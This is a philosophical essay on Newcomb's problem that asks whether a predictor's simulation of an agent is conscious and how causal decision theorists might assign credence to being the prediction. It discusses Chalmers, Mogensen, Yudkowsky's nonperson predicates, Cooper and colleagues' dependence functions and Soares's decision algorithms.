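Theories of consciousness differ on whether a faithful digital simulation would be conscious. Under a functionalist theory, it would be. Global workspace theory, for example, equates consciousness with broadcasting information to many specialised processes in the brain, and a program can broadcast information too.

David Chalmers has given what may be the best argument that material makes no difference to consciousness. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets it out before criticising it. The argument starts with a man called Dave, who is watching a colourful basketball game. In a series of systems, silicon chips replace more and more of his neurons, each chip doing exactly what the neuron did, until the last system, Robot, is all silicon. If Robot has no experiences, then consciousness either vanishes abruptly when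 a single neuron is replaced or fades along the way. Chalmers thinks an abrupt loss would require an arbitrary break in the laws of nature. If consciousness fades, a system halfway along, called Joe, sees tepid pink where Dave sees bright red. But Joe's parts work together just as Dave's do, so he reports a vivid red and can't notice that he is wrong. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational, properly functioning being could be so wrong about its own experience.

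Mogensen replies on behalf of a biological theory. Water is liquid H₂O, so a different clear, drinkable liquid would not be water. Consciousness might similarly be a kind of organised activity in neural tissue, and each experience a pattern across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no sharp line for how much of a brain must consist of neurons. There is then no fact about whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. So his consciousness doesn't stop at a particular neuron, and it doesn't fade in Chalmers's sense, because he has no dim experience that he mistakes for a vivid one.

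This reply works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers deny. It also requires each experience to be a pattern across the whole brain, and Mogensen considers this assumption the weakest part of the reply. He concludes only that people should be less confident that something physically very unlike a brain could be conscious.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, gives a different reason to doubt that the predictor's model has experiences. On this theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The program it runs doesn't matter in itself. Supporters conclude that an ordinary computer would have next to no consciousness even while simulating a brain neuron by neuron, though a machine with physical circuits wired like a brain might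 have plenty. If two predictors ran equally faithful models on different hardware, the agent could then be inside one model but not the other. Chalmers's argument does not directly rule this out, because the chips in Robot are connected as Dave's neurons were, while an ordinary computer only stores and updates a record of the connections.

*Simulation hypothesis and substrate-independence of mental states*, a forum post, raises a more general objection. It describes a simulation as a way to follow how a system develops, not a way to bring the system into existence. On this account, changing the simulation does nothing to the thing simulated. That is true of the real agent, but changing the predictor's simulation can still change what the predictor puts in the box.

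A commenter on another forum post, *We are not living in a simulation*, argued that if our universe is simulated, what we think we know about brains and experience is false. At most, we could show that *we* can't create a conscious simulation. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses biology to answer Bostrom. It matters less in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor copies a simulated agent's memories from a real person. Unless the predictor tampers with them, the agent's memories of neuroscience are true of the predictor's world whether the agent is real or simulated, much as Dup's memories accurately record Dr. Evil's childhood.

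### Whether a predictor could avoid making a person

If any accurate model of a person had to be conscious, these disagreements would make no difference to an agent facing an accurate predictor. In his December 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives some reasons to suspect this, though his concern is ethical. He worries that a powerful AI trying to understand the people around it would form models of them that were themselves people, and would destroy each model it found to be wrong.

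Yudkowsky starts from the history of astronomy. Early models of the planets used cycles and epicycles, but the accurate ones that replaced them tracked a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment. The most accurate model of a human being may be a simulation in the same way. It would have to predict everything people do, including their talk about the mystery of subjective experience. If asked whether it was conscious, an accurate model of Yudkowsky would answer that it seemed to be, "for much the same reason I do". He thinks such a model would likely be a person, though he isn't certain. He answers the suggestion that a model full of abstractions couldn't be conscious by saying that an abstract element is still a working part of the computation, and that nobody knows whether the whole is sentient.

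Yudkowsky wants a *nonperson predicate*, a test that returns 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. Anything that gets a 0 is therefore not a person, but something that gets a 1 may or may not be. Such a test could wrongly reject many harmless models and still be useful, and it would not require a full theory of consciousness. He says he has only trivial tests of this kind. One of his readers added that the AI might still be allowed to reason about a forbidden model's abstract properties, as long as it never ran the model.

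A scrupulous predictor with a good nonperson predicate would use only models that the predicate scored 0, meaning that they are not people. An agent who knew this, and who thought that only conscious models count, could be sure of being real and would take both boxes. If the predictor has no such predicate, the agent can rely only on its own opinion about whether the model is conscious.

Yudkowsky's argument is most persuasive when the agent's choice depends on thoughts about consciousness. If the agent decides by asking whether it is having experiences, a predictor who works through the deliberation must reproduce that question and its answer. But if the agent settled the matter long ago, the predictor could skip the deliberation, as in Wolfgang's counterexample to Aaronson.

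### The unconscious simulation that reasons the same way

Suppose a woman follows CDT and wants the money for a hospital. She knows the predictor ran a faithful simulation of her on an ordinary computer, and she is certain that no ordinary computer has experiences. In front of the boxes, she reasons as follows.

1. I am having experiences.
2. The predictor's model has none, so I am not the model.
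3. I am therefore the real agent, and the opaque box is already either full or empty.
4. Taking both boxes gets the hospital $1,000 more in either case.

She takes both boxes. Earlier, the computer went through a corresponding series of steps, starting with one that represented "I am having experiences", and reached the same choice. The predictor therefore left the box empty, and the hospital gets $1,000. If she had ignored her own consciousness and divided her credence between being real and being simulated, she would have taken one box, the simulation would have too, and the hospital would have $1,000,000.

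Critics can say that this shows a flaw in the reasoning. The woman's first step, her judgement that she is conscious, also occurs in the model, where it is false. Any check she might make on that judgement also occurs in the model, if the check can influence what she does. Her judgement therefore seems to be no evidence that she is conscious, just as a thermometer that gives the same reading in hot and cold water is no evidence of the water's temperature.

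Her defenders can reply that her evidence is the experience itself, not her judgement that she is having it. The model isn't conscious, so it contains nobody who could have misleading evidence. Her case differs from Dr. Evil's in this respect. If everyone who remembered being Dr. Evil concluded that he was Dr. Evil, Dup would be wrong, and the Force would torture him for it. But if everyone who experienced standing before these boxes concluded that she was real, everyone would be right. Bostrom supports his indifference principle by arguing that if almost everyone were in a simulation and bet that they were, almost everyone would win. By the same standard, the woman should bet that she is real.

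The defence works only if the computer doesn't count as one of the bettors. Mogensen notes that, on a functional account of belief, Joe believes that his faded experiences are vivid. On the same account, the woman's model believes that it is conscious. If that counts as a mistaken belief, the policy of concluding that one is real succeeds in one case out of two. The disagreement is over whether an agent's evidence consists of its experiences or of the states that drive its reasoning. A faithful model is certain to share only the second kind of evidence. Someone who thinks that experience is the more basic kind has no reason to abandon that view because a machine can reproduce the agent's words.

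The lost million also doesn't show that she was wrong about where she was. The box was empty before she began to deliberate, and taking it alone would have left the hospital with nothing. Causal theorists have always accepted this kind of loss in Newcomb's problem, and a reward for holding a belief isn't evidence that the belief is true. Even Cooper and colleagues, who looked for self-locating beliefs that would make CDT agree with the policy with the highest payoff, require that those beliefs not depend on what the agent values. If changing the prizes can't change who the woman might be, the size of her loss can't settle who she might be either.

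The loss makes the simulation proposal much less attractive, since the proposal was supposed to let a causal theorist one-box without violating her theory and leave rich. By CDT's own standard, if the woman could prepare before the predictor scanned her, she should become someone who ignores her own consciousness when facing predictors.

### An agent with no experiences

Some agents who face predictors may not be conscious. A version of Newcomb's problem on the website Constructor Theory has an automaton as its player and puppies as the prize. A perfect simulation of the automaton must allow that the boxes could still be empty and that its own choice will determine how they are filled. It therefore opens one box, to get as many puppies as possible for the automaton outside. The automaton also opens one box, by the same reasoning, which never refers to experience.

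If only conscious beings occupy locations, the automaton can't be in the model or in front of the real boxes. With no location to assign credence to, it can't use CDT to calculate what to do. CDT therefore doesn't recommend two-boxing to it, because at the original stakes that recommendation requires an agent to be at least 99.9 per cent sure of being the real one. An automaton that has to act needs another account of where it might be.

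The natural way to repair this view is to return to the argument from evidence. A conscious agent can rule out being an unconscious model because it has evidence that the model lacks. An unconscious agent also lacks that evidence, so it can't rule out being an unconscious model. Consciousness then matters only when the agent is conscious and the model isn't. The repaired view has a strange result. An unconscious machine would take one box and collect $1,000,000 for the hospital, while a conscious woman with the same aims, facing a predictor who had simulated her on the same machine, would take both boxes and collect $1,000.

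Many artificial agents could not use consciousness to tell whether they were in a simulation. If a program runs on an ordinary computer and the predictor runs an exact copy of it on another computer of the same type, either both are conscious or neither is. The program could know this without knowing whether it was conscious. The consciousness condition matters most for people, whose brains are very different from anything a predictor is likely to use.

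### Being unsure whether the simulation is conscious

The woman with the hospital was certain that the computer had no experiences, but few people can claim such certainty. Suppose a conscious agent knows the simulation took place and thinks that only a conscious simulation counts. Let *c* be the agent's credence that the simulation is conscious. With probability *c*, two subjects face what seem to be the boxes; otherwise only one does.

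One way to proceed is to leave these probabilities alone and divide each between the subjects it covers. The agent's credence in being simulated is then half of *c*, or

*c* / 2.

The other way is to count subjects across the possibilities. The expected number of real subjects is 1 and the expected number of simulated ones is *c*, so the credence is

*c* / (1 + *c*).

Cooper and colleagues apply both methods, which they call halfing and thirding, to a predictor who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run a simulation. Halfing gives 1/4 and thirding gives 1/3, matching the formulas when *c* is 1/2. The same choice arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a subject wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. Neal finds the arguments for thirding conclusive there, while Lewis and Bostrom have defended halfing.

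With *c* at 0.01, halfing gives 0.005 and thirding gives about 0.0099, both well above the threshold of 1/1001 for the original stakes. The expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by $4,005 with halfing and by about $8,911 with thirding. Taking both boxes is justified only if *c* is below about 0.2 per cent with halfing or 0.1 per cent with thirding. A biological theorist who is 99 per cent sure that computers can't be conscious should therefore still take one box. Mogensen's criticism of Chalmers, even if it succeeds, is a reason to be less confident in functionalism, but not to be 99.8 per cent sure that it is false.

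Because of this uncertainty, the agent also avoids the loss that the woman suffered. Even if the simulation is unconscious, it does the same calculation as the agent, with the same value of *c*, and takes one box, so the real agent finds the million. By the agent's own causal standards, though, the only effect of leaving the other box behind was to cost the agent $1,000.

When the uncertainty concerns consciousness, thirding has the awkward effect of making the agent more confident that the simulation is conscious, because more subjects exist if it is. One simulation raises a credence of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the predictor ran a thousand, and the agent counted each as a separate subject, the credence would rise to 91 per cent, although the agent had learned nothing about how minds work. Counting subjects across rival theories of consciousness also seems odd, since the false theories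 may be necessarily false, while a coin could have landed the other way. Neal would probably not think this difference matters, because he says that readers of his thought experiments may replace the coin with uncertainty about whether the 1,341,735th digit of π is even or odd, which also has only one possible answer.

When the prizes are closer in size, opinions about consciousness matter more. If the opaque box holds at most $1,500, the threshold is 0.4, and *c* must exceed 2/3 with thirding or 0.8 with halfing. Someone who thinks it 70 per cent likely that a faithful simulation would be conscious should then take one box with thirding and both with halfing. Doubt about whether the predictor ran a faithful simulation lowers the credence further at any stakes, because *c* must be multiplied by the probability that it did. If an agent puts that probability at 10 per cent and *c* at 1 per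 cent, the product is 0.001. At the original stakes, halfing then favours taking both boxes, and thirding leaves the agent exactly indifferent.

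## The view that anything whose output depends on the agent's counts

An agent may want a test that is easier to apply than judging whether a computer is conscious before it chooses a box. Cooper and colleagues suggest one that refers only to behaviour. They write that even if the predictor simulates nobody, perhaps the agent should think that it might be the prediction. A possible justification they give is that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. An agent who is sure that the forecast will match its choice could then treat the forecast as an exact copy of itself.

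On this view, the woman who wanted the money for a hospital was wrong to exclude the unconscious simulation, because it chose as she did. She would also have to count a coarse model that left out most of her memories.

Caspar Oesterheld, one of the paper's three authors, wrote a blog post on a related subject in October 2017, *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, which Treutlein (2017) linked to in a post of the same name. A phenomenological bridge is a hypothesis about which process in the world an agent's experiences belong to. An agent needs one to find itself in even a complete description of the world. A behaviourist, in the usual sense, would look for a process that does what the agent does, whatever it is made of and whether or not it feels anything.

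Cooper and colleagues turn their suggestion into the mathematical question of whether an agent can always find reasonable beliefs about where it is that make CDT agree with the *ex ante* optimal policy. This is the policy with the highest expected payoff when judged before the problem begins. They calculate that payoff as an evidential theorist would, by supposing that the agent has the policy, so the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem is to one-box.

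### Twins in different shoes

The behavioural test and the standard of indistinguishability give different answers when two agents choose alike but can tell themselves apart, like Carlsmith's copies in red and blue hats. A similar example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason alike but wear differently coloured shoes. Neither twin should give any credence to being the other by the standard of indistinguishability, so each should testify against her sister according to CDT, though both would do better if neither did.

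Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, which make all the same observations as the agent, from *decision-theoretic copies*, which act as the agent does in all relevant situations. The twins are decision-theoretic copies but not exact ones. The paper's main framework treats the two kinds alike because it doesn't include observations.

One reason for leaving observations out is that CDT can miss the optimal policy when the things an agent thinks it might be differ from the things whose choices depend on its own, as in the shoes example. Cooper and colleagues also don't want to assume that a predictor runs a known number of simulations with particular observations. In an appendix, they put observations back in and get the same results by considering what the agent does after each observation while holding fixed what it does after the others.

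### Dependence functions

In the paper, an agent chooses a policy, meaning a probability for each act. Let *p* be the probability that it takes one box. A *dependence function* gives the probability of a prediction, or of someone else's act, for each policy the agent might have. If *F*(*p*) is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box, then a perfect predictor has *F*(*p*) = *p*. A predictor who is right three times in four has

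*F*(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*,

which is 0.75 for an agent sure to take one box and 0.25 for an agent sure to take both. A predictor who pays no attention to the agent has a flat function.

Cooper and colleagues call anything with a dependence function a *dependant*. The real agent in front of the boxes is also a dependant, usually with *F*(*p*) = *p*, though *F* would be different if a drug sometimes made the agent choose at random.

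Once agents can randomise, CDT needs an assumption about how the agent will act elsewhere, since the value of an act in one place can depend on what happens in another. The paper assumes that the agent expects to follow its policy everywhere else. A policy is *ratifiable* if CDT still recommends it to an agent who expects to follow it. Let *V*(*a* | π) be the expected payoff of taking act *a* only at the agent's present location, wherever that is, while everything else goes as policy π implies. Then π is ratifiable if every act it gives positive probability has the highest *V*.

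### Forecasts made from sampled choices

The easiest dependence functions to handle are those that a predictor could produce by running simulations. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent *N* times, the agent randomises afresh each time, and the predictor applies some rule *g* to the list of choices. Then

*F*(*p*) = the expected value of *g*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ),

where *n* = *N* and each *A* is an independent choice made with the agent's policy. An agent can then use ordinary thirding. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had shown in 1997 that, when all the dependants are copies of this kind, thirding always makes the *ex ante* optimal policy ratifiable.

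Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependence function has this form exactly when the probability of each outcome is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts and can be written without negative coefficients. For the predictor who is right three times in four, the probability of a full box is

0.25 + 0.5*p* = 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*).

The predictor could therefore sample one choice, act on it with probability 0.75, and otherwise do the opposite. The probability of an empty box has the same form, with the two coefficients swapped.

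The function 4*p*(1 − *p*) fails the test. A predictor that uses it is certain to fill the box for an agent who tosses a fair coin, and certain to leave it empty for an agent who has settled on either choice. No finite number of samples could achieve this, because the coin might come out the same way every time, and the predictor would then be unable to tell the agent who tossed it from one who had already decided.

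When a function is continuous but not of the required form, a predictor can approximate it by sampling many choices and applying the function to the proportion that were one-boxing. As the number of samples grows, the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original. The same is true of at least some ratifiable policies. But Cooper and colleagues show that the choice of approximation matters, because adding small, rapid wiggles to the function can make even bad policies look ratifiable however close the approximation gets.

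### Matching the slope

An agent can avoid the approximation if it knows roughly what it is going to do. An agent using CDT considers only what would change if it acted differently in one place, so the model needs to be accurate only for small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with two bank robbers, Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora will be woken twice and face the choice each time, and the second time she won't remember the first. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gets 2 more by defecting, so ordinary CDT recommends it.

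In one version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time. If her policy is to cooperate with probability *p*, she will actually cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. She believes that Theodora will cooperate on both wakings with the same overall probability, and therefore on each waking with probability

√(0.1 + 0.8*p*).

Cooperating lowers Dorothea's payoff by 2, but Theodora's cooperation raises it by 3. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2 + (0.1 + 0.8*p*), which rises from 2.1 if she plans to defect to 2.9 if she plans to cooperate, so her optimal policy is to cooperate for certain.

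A square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of sampled choices gives this function exactly. But if Dorothea expects to cooperate, she can imagine that Theodora simulates her once on each waking, then cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. These numbers match the value and slope of the square root at *p* = 1. Dorothea then has three possible locations, each with credence 1/3.

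- If she is herself, choosing to cooperate raises her probability of actually cooperating by 0.8, at a cost of 1.6.
- If she is in the simulation on either of Theodora's wakings, choosing to cooperate raises the probability that Theodora cooperates on that waking by 0.422. Theodora cooperates on the other waking with probability 0.949, so the probability that she cooperates on both rises by 0.4, which is worth 1.2.

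Cooperating is ahead by 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.27, so the policy is ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependence function has a local model of this kind exactly when it is differentiable, that is, has a well-defined slope.

The simulations in this example are imaginary. If Dorothea expected to follow a different policy, she might have to imagine Theodora using a different rule or running a different number of simulations. Dorothea also cares only about her own prison sentence, even supposing that she is somewhere in Theodora's deliberations. A simulation of Dorothea might share that concern, but Theodora would not. It is easier to assume that a simulated agent wants the real agent to be rich when a simulated agent actually exists.

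### Credence without simulations

Cooper and colleagues then drop the imaginary simulations. Their general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, assigns each dependant a weight ρ and a *transformation function* τ. The weight affects how much credence the agent gives to being that dependant. The transformation function maps each act the agent might choose in the dependant's place to how the dependant would act.

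When there are two acts, the conditions are simple. Let *F*′(*p*) be the slope of the dependence function at the policy the agent expects to follow. Then

τ(one-box) = *F*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*F*′(*p*)/ρ

τ(two-box) = *F*(*p*) − *p F*′(*p*)/ρ.

Both values must lie between 0 and 1, since they are probabilities. Subtracting the second from the first gives

τ(one-box) − τ(two-box) = *F*′(*p*)/ρ.

This difference is the effect the agent attributes to its choice if it is the dependant. The effect multiplied by the weight always equals the slope, so an agent who doubles the weight must halve the effect. The weight cannot be too small, because τ must be a probability, but nothing prevents it from being large.

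The agent's credence that it is in a given state is proportional to the weight of the dependant acting there times the expected number of times the state occurs. If all the weights are 1, this is thirding. If a simulation model is available, the agent can get the same beliefs by setting the weight equal to the number of simulations. But the weight does not always correspond to a number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues construct a case in which a weight of 2 is allowed but no model with an average of two simulations or fewer works.

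### Three accounts of one predictor

The predictor who is right three times in four has a dependence function with a slope of 0.5. This view leaves an agent at least three ways to think about that predictor.

The predictor might toss a fair coin to decide whether to simulate the agent, then follow the simulated choice if there is one and otherwise decide at random whether to fill the box. Under thirding, the agent has credence 1/3 that it is being simulated, as before, and if it is, its choice determines what goes in the box.

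The predictor might instead always simulate the agent once and, a quarter of the time, act as if the simulated agent had made the opposite choice. This corresponds to a weight of 1. The agent's credence in being simulated is 1/2, but one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by only 0.5.

The agent might also use the smallest weight that the general method allows. If it expects to one-box, *F*(*p*) is 0.75, so τ(one-box) is 0.75 and τ(two-box) is 0.75 − 0.5/ρ. The second value cannot be negative, so the weight must be at least 2/3. With a weight of 2/3, the agent has credence 0.4 that it is the prediction, and its choice makes a difference of 0.75 if it is.

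| Account | Credence in being the prediction | Effect on the chance of a full box | Expected gain from one-boxing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a coin toss | 1/3 | 1 | $333,333 | $667 |
| Weight 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | $250,000 | $500 |
| Weight 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | $300,000 | $600 |

In each row, the gain is 500 times the cost. The ratio would be the same even if an agent chose a weight of 9 and was 90 per cent confident that it was the prediction, although the effect of its choice would then be only 1/18.

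The three accounts also agree at other stakes, all recommending one-boxing when the large prize is more than $2,000, which is also when one-boxing has the higher expected payoff *ex ante*. By contrast, an agent who uses halfing in the coin-toss model has credence 1/4 in being simulated, so CDT recommends one-boxing only if the prize is above $3,000. With a prize of $2,500, this agent would take both boxes, although a policy of taking one has an expected payoff $250 higher.

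### The gene test as a location

A predictor that reads the agent's DNA could also be right three times in four. Cooper and colleagues don't specify how a dependant comes to depend on the agent's policy, and the dependence need not be causal. If the agent's policy is evidence of its genes, the DNA test can have the same dependence function as a predictor that runs simulations. The agent could then have credence 0.4 in being the result of a DNA test, in which case it should one-box according to CDT.

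This view departs greatly from Neal's proposal, in which the agent might be inside the model because the predictor had reproduced its mind. In the medical cases, someone could give some credence to being the gene behind both the illness and the pleasant habit, and give up the habit to be healthy. One of the main attractions of causal decision theory is that it avoids this advice. An agent can escape the conclusion if it already knows its own inclinations so well that it would learn nothing more about its genes from its choice. The dependence function is then flat and the agent can give the gene a weight of zero, but many people don't know themselves that well.

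The original justification does not support a view this broad. Cooper and colleagues suggested that an agent might identify with something that will act exactly as it does. Their general method also covers things that act like the agent only some of the time, and things that do the opposite. For a contrarian predictor that fills the box only when it expects two-boxing, the function is *F*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, and the transformation function can exchange the two acts. An agent may have good reason to take account of such a predictor, but it is much less clear why the agent should suspect that it *is* the predictor.

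### What the method guarantees

Theorem 4 of the paper describes exactly which policies the general method makes ratifiable. Let *U*(π) be the *ex ante* expected payoff of policy π, and let ∂*U*/∂π(*a*) be the rate at which it changes as the policy shifts towards act *a*. If every dependence function is differentiable, π is ratifiable if and only if

∂*U*/∂π(*a*) ≤ 0 for every act *a*.

A policy is ratifiable, meaning the agent can stand by it, exactly when no slight shift towards any act would increase the payoff the agent expects at the outset. The best policy always meets this condition.

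For the predictor who is right three times in four, the expected payoff increases by $499,000 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. With a weight of ρ, CDT's expected advantage for one-boxing is $499,000/(1 + ρ). This is positive for any weight, so one-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

Other problems have several ratifiable policies, and some of them may be bad. In the first version of the twins' case, Dorothea takes no drug, and Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

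1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³,

as she would if she usually followed the majority of three sampled choices. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, for an expected payoff of about 2.2. Cooper and colleagues find two other ratifiable policies. One is to defect for certain, which is worth about 2.1, and the other is to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is worth about 1.7 and is the worst policy available.

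Dorothea can get stuck on defecting because the curve is flat at *p* = 0. If she expects to defect, she thinks choosing differently in one place would not affect Theodora, so she sees no reason to do it. An agent who started with the right expectation could keep to the best policy, but CDT would not lead every agent to it. An evidential theorist who compared whole policies would choose the best one.

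### Poisoned wine and shared coins

The guarantee fails if the dependence function can jump. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent who receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if there was any chance that the agent would drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1 to the agent, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. If *p* is the probability of drinking, the probability of poison is 0 when *p* = 0 and 1 when *p* > 0. The only optimal policy is never to drink.

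An agent who expects to follow that policy has a reason to abandon it. If the agent is the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because nobody is going to drink the wine. If it is the person with the bottle, the wine is safe and would be pleasant to drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking.

Theorem 5 shows that no reasonable beliefs about location can solve this. Cooper and colleagues call a theory of such beliefs *faithful* if it satisfies two conditions for every dependant that always has the agent's own policy and has some chance of existing. The theory must give some credence to being that dependant, and it must imply that choosing an act makes the dependant more likely to perform it. They call a theory *fanciful* if it ever gives credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. In symbols, the theorem says that there is a problem with a single optimal policy π\*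 such that, for every theory *X* that is faithful and not fanciful,

*V*ₓ(*a* | π\*) > *V*ₓ(π\* | π\*) for some act *a*,

where *V*ₓ is CDT's expected payoff given the beliefs that *X* supplies. In the wine case, *a* is drinking. Faithfulness requires some credence in holding the bottle, and a theory that isn't fanciful can't add the thought that the wine might be poisoned.

Giving up these conditions creates another problem. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent who acts twice, each time with a probability equal to *p* rounded down to the nearest 1/*n*. They show that if a theory makes the best policy ratifiable whatever the payoffs, it must treat the agent's choice as making no difference whenever the agent's policy is mixed. Every mixed policy is then ratifiable, however poor. The rounding steps can be as small as one likes, so the problem arises even for dependants that are almost perfect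 copies.

A predictor that only samples choices could not behave like the one in the wine case, because it could never be sure of distinguishing an agent who would never drink from one who would drink once in a trillion times. But Cooper and colleagues mention predictors that can run an agent's source code and work out its probabilities directly, and such a predictor might detect the difference.

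The method also requires each dependant to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor simulates the agent, then puts $3 in the box that the simulated agent did not take, or in a box chosen at random if it took neither. If the real and simulated agents toss separate coins to choose a box, the real agent finds the money half the time, for an expected profit of 50 cents. If their coins always land the same way, the real agent always picks the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither.

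That policy is not ratifiable. An agent who expects to refuse both boxes thinks that, if it is real, each box has an even chance of containing $3, so either is worth buying at $1. If it is simulated, its choice doesn't matter, since the real agent will refuse anyway. As long as it gives some credence to being real, it should buy a box according to CDT. The assumption is hardest to satisfy when the model is most exact, because a simulation that reproduced everything about the agent, including the noise in its brain, would make the same supposedly random choice.

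### Whether these beliefs answer to evidence

Ordinarily, a belief about where one is should depend on what one has learned about the world. Cooper and colleagues instead start from a policy and look for beliefs that would support it. They say they want beliefs that "*justify* good policies". They ignore the colour of the twins' shoes partly because paying attention to it would prevent CDT from finding the best policy. They also reject a simpler account, in which a dependant applies its dependence function directly to the agent's policy, partly because that account fails to make the optimal policy ratifiable in a case they examine. A sceptic can object that the beliefs should come before the policy, since the twin can see her shoes and the benefits of ignoring their colour are no evidence that she is her sister.

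The freedom to choose a weight makes the objection more serious. If an agent knows that the predictor tosses a coin before simulating it, it has a reason to prefer a credence of 1/3 to one of 1/2. If it knows only that the predictor is right three times in four, the general method lets it adopt 0.4, or 0.9, without learning anything more. If the agent always uses the smallest permitted weight, its credence depends on its plans. When it expects to one-box, its credence in being the prediction is 0.4, but when it expects to toss a fair coin, the smallest weight falls to 1/2 and the credence to 1/3. Switching from the first plan to the second would therefore make the agent more confident of being real, and a change of plan is a strange reason for that.

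Part of the answer is that the beliefs must not depend on what the agent values. Otherwise the project would be trivial in many cases, since one could raise the credence in being the prediction whenever the prize made one-boxing attractive. The requirement means that the same rule for forming beliefs has to work for every set of payoffs, and Theorem 4 shows that one rule can do so whenever the dependence functions are differentiable. This is a substantial result, and adjusting the credence to suit one prize could not have produced it. The prizes can still influence the beliefs indirectly, because they help determine which policy the agent expects to follow, and the weights may vary with the policy.

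Faithfulness and the ban on fanciful beliefs also rule out some convenient beliefs. An agent can't ignore a perfect copy of itself, and it can't talk itself out of the wine by imagining poison that has no chance of being there. Theorem 5 would be hard to explain if the only aim were to get the right answer by any means. But these conditions are a weak guide to what the evidence supports. They require some credence in being a perfect copy but don't fix how much, and they allow credence in being a gene test.

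A defender could agree with Adlam that evidence does not determine these credences. If the evidence leaves a range of credences open, an agent might as well choose one that helps it. This defence is reasonable for an agent that already has grounds to think it might be in the model and is unsure how seriously to take the possibility. It does not work for an agent whose evidence rules the possibility out, such as a twin who is looking at her own shoes.

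The weights might also be a matter of convention. They don't appear in the condition in Theorem 4, so agents who use different weights can stand by the same policies. On this reading, "credence 0.4 with effect 0.75" and "credence 0.5 with effect 0.5" express the same fact about the slope of the dependence function, and neither is a claim about where the agent is. The mathematics would still hold, but a causal theorist would lose Neal's reason to one-box, which was that she might really be the one whose choice fills the box.

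The bookkeeping reading also doesn't work for anyone who cares which person they are. In the paper's framework, payoffs depend only on how events turn out, not on which location the agent occupies. But Dr. Evil cares whether *he* is the one who will be tortured. He has less to fear if his credence in being the duplicate is 0.4 than if it is 0.9, and he can't make up the difference by changing his estimate of how much effect his surrender would have.

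## The view that the predictor runs the agent's decision procedure, not the agent

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that predicting a simple choice usually takes something between a gene test and a full simulation. A gene test includes none of the agent's reasoning, so it is hard to believe that the agent might be one. A full simulation includes all of that reasoning, along with much that has nothing to do with the boxes. Soares argued this in notes to Carlsmith, whose essay describes software twins so alike that whatever one draws on a whiteboard, the other draws too.

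### What Omicron can foresee

To predict what you will draw, a predictor would need a copy of your whole mind, since almost anything in it might influence the drawing. Soares imagines a weaker predictor called Omicron, the little sister of Omega, which is what writers often call the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Omicron can't predict what you will draw, but she can easily predict whether you will take one box.

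Soares explains this by distinguishing a person from the person's decision algorithm, the rules that turn beliefs and goals into a choice. The person who has felt the wind on his face exists only once, in front of the boxes. But Omicron may already have worked through that person's algorithm for one simple problem, and Soares counts accurate reasoning about an algorithm's output as a run of the algorithm.

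Soares thinks the box is full because the algorithm takes one box, and he is a person who follows the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that he himself controls what Omicron put in the box. Suppose someone uses a calculator to find out whether 7 divides 1331, and bets on the answer. Later, someone else uses another calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, which includes the same division as a step. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. Soares sees himself as a longer calculation of this kind.

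Two very different people can use the same procedure to make a particular decision. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Soares expects that he and Carlsmith would both recognise the game, do the same arithmetic and make the same choice. But if each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same thing, they would probably fail to match, because each would rely on details of himself that the other lacks.

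### How a model can leave things out

A coarse model can be accurate because many different states of mind lead to the same choice. Let *m* be everything in the agent's mind as it decides, including its sensations, memories and trains of thought, and let *D*(*m*) be the choice that results. Let *s*(*m*) be a short summary containing only the payoffs, the predictor's record and the agent's aims. If the rest makes no difference, there is a simpler rule *d* such that

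*D*(*m*) = *d*(*s*(*m*)).

A predictor who knows the summary and the rule can foresee the choice without knowing *m*. The model will be wrong only when a detail left out of the summary changes the choice. If that happens in one case in a hundred, the predictor is still right 99 per cent of the time. At the original stakes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff under EDT whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

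An agent can make itself predictable in this way by reducing its problem to an abstract one. It notes the payoffs and how the prediction depends on its choice, then applies a rule it has already chosen, regardless of the weather or who is asking. Soares thinks he can do this because he made up his mind about such problems long ago. He admits that someone still torn over Newcomb's problem may choose based on quirks of personality and the last argument they heard, so that person and their decision algorithm are nearly the same thing.

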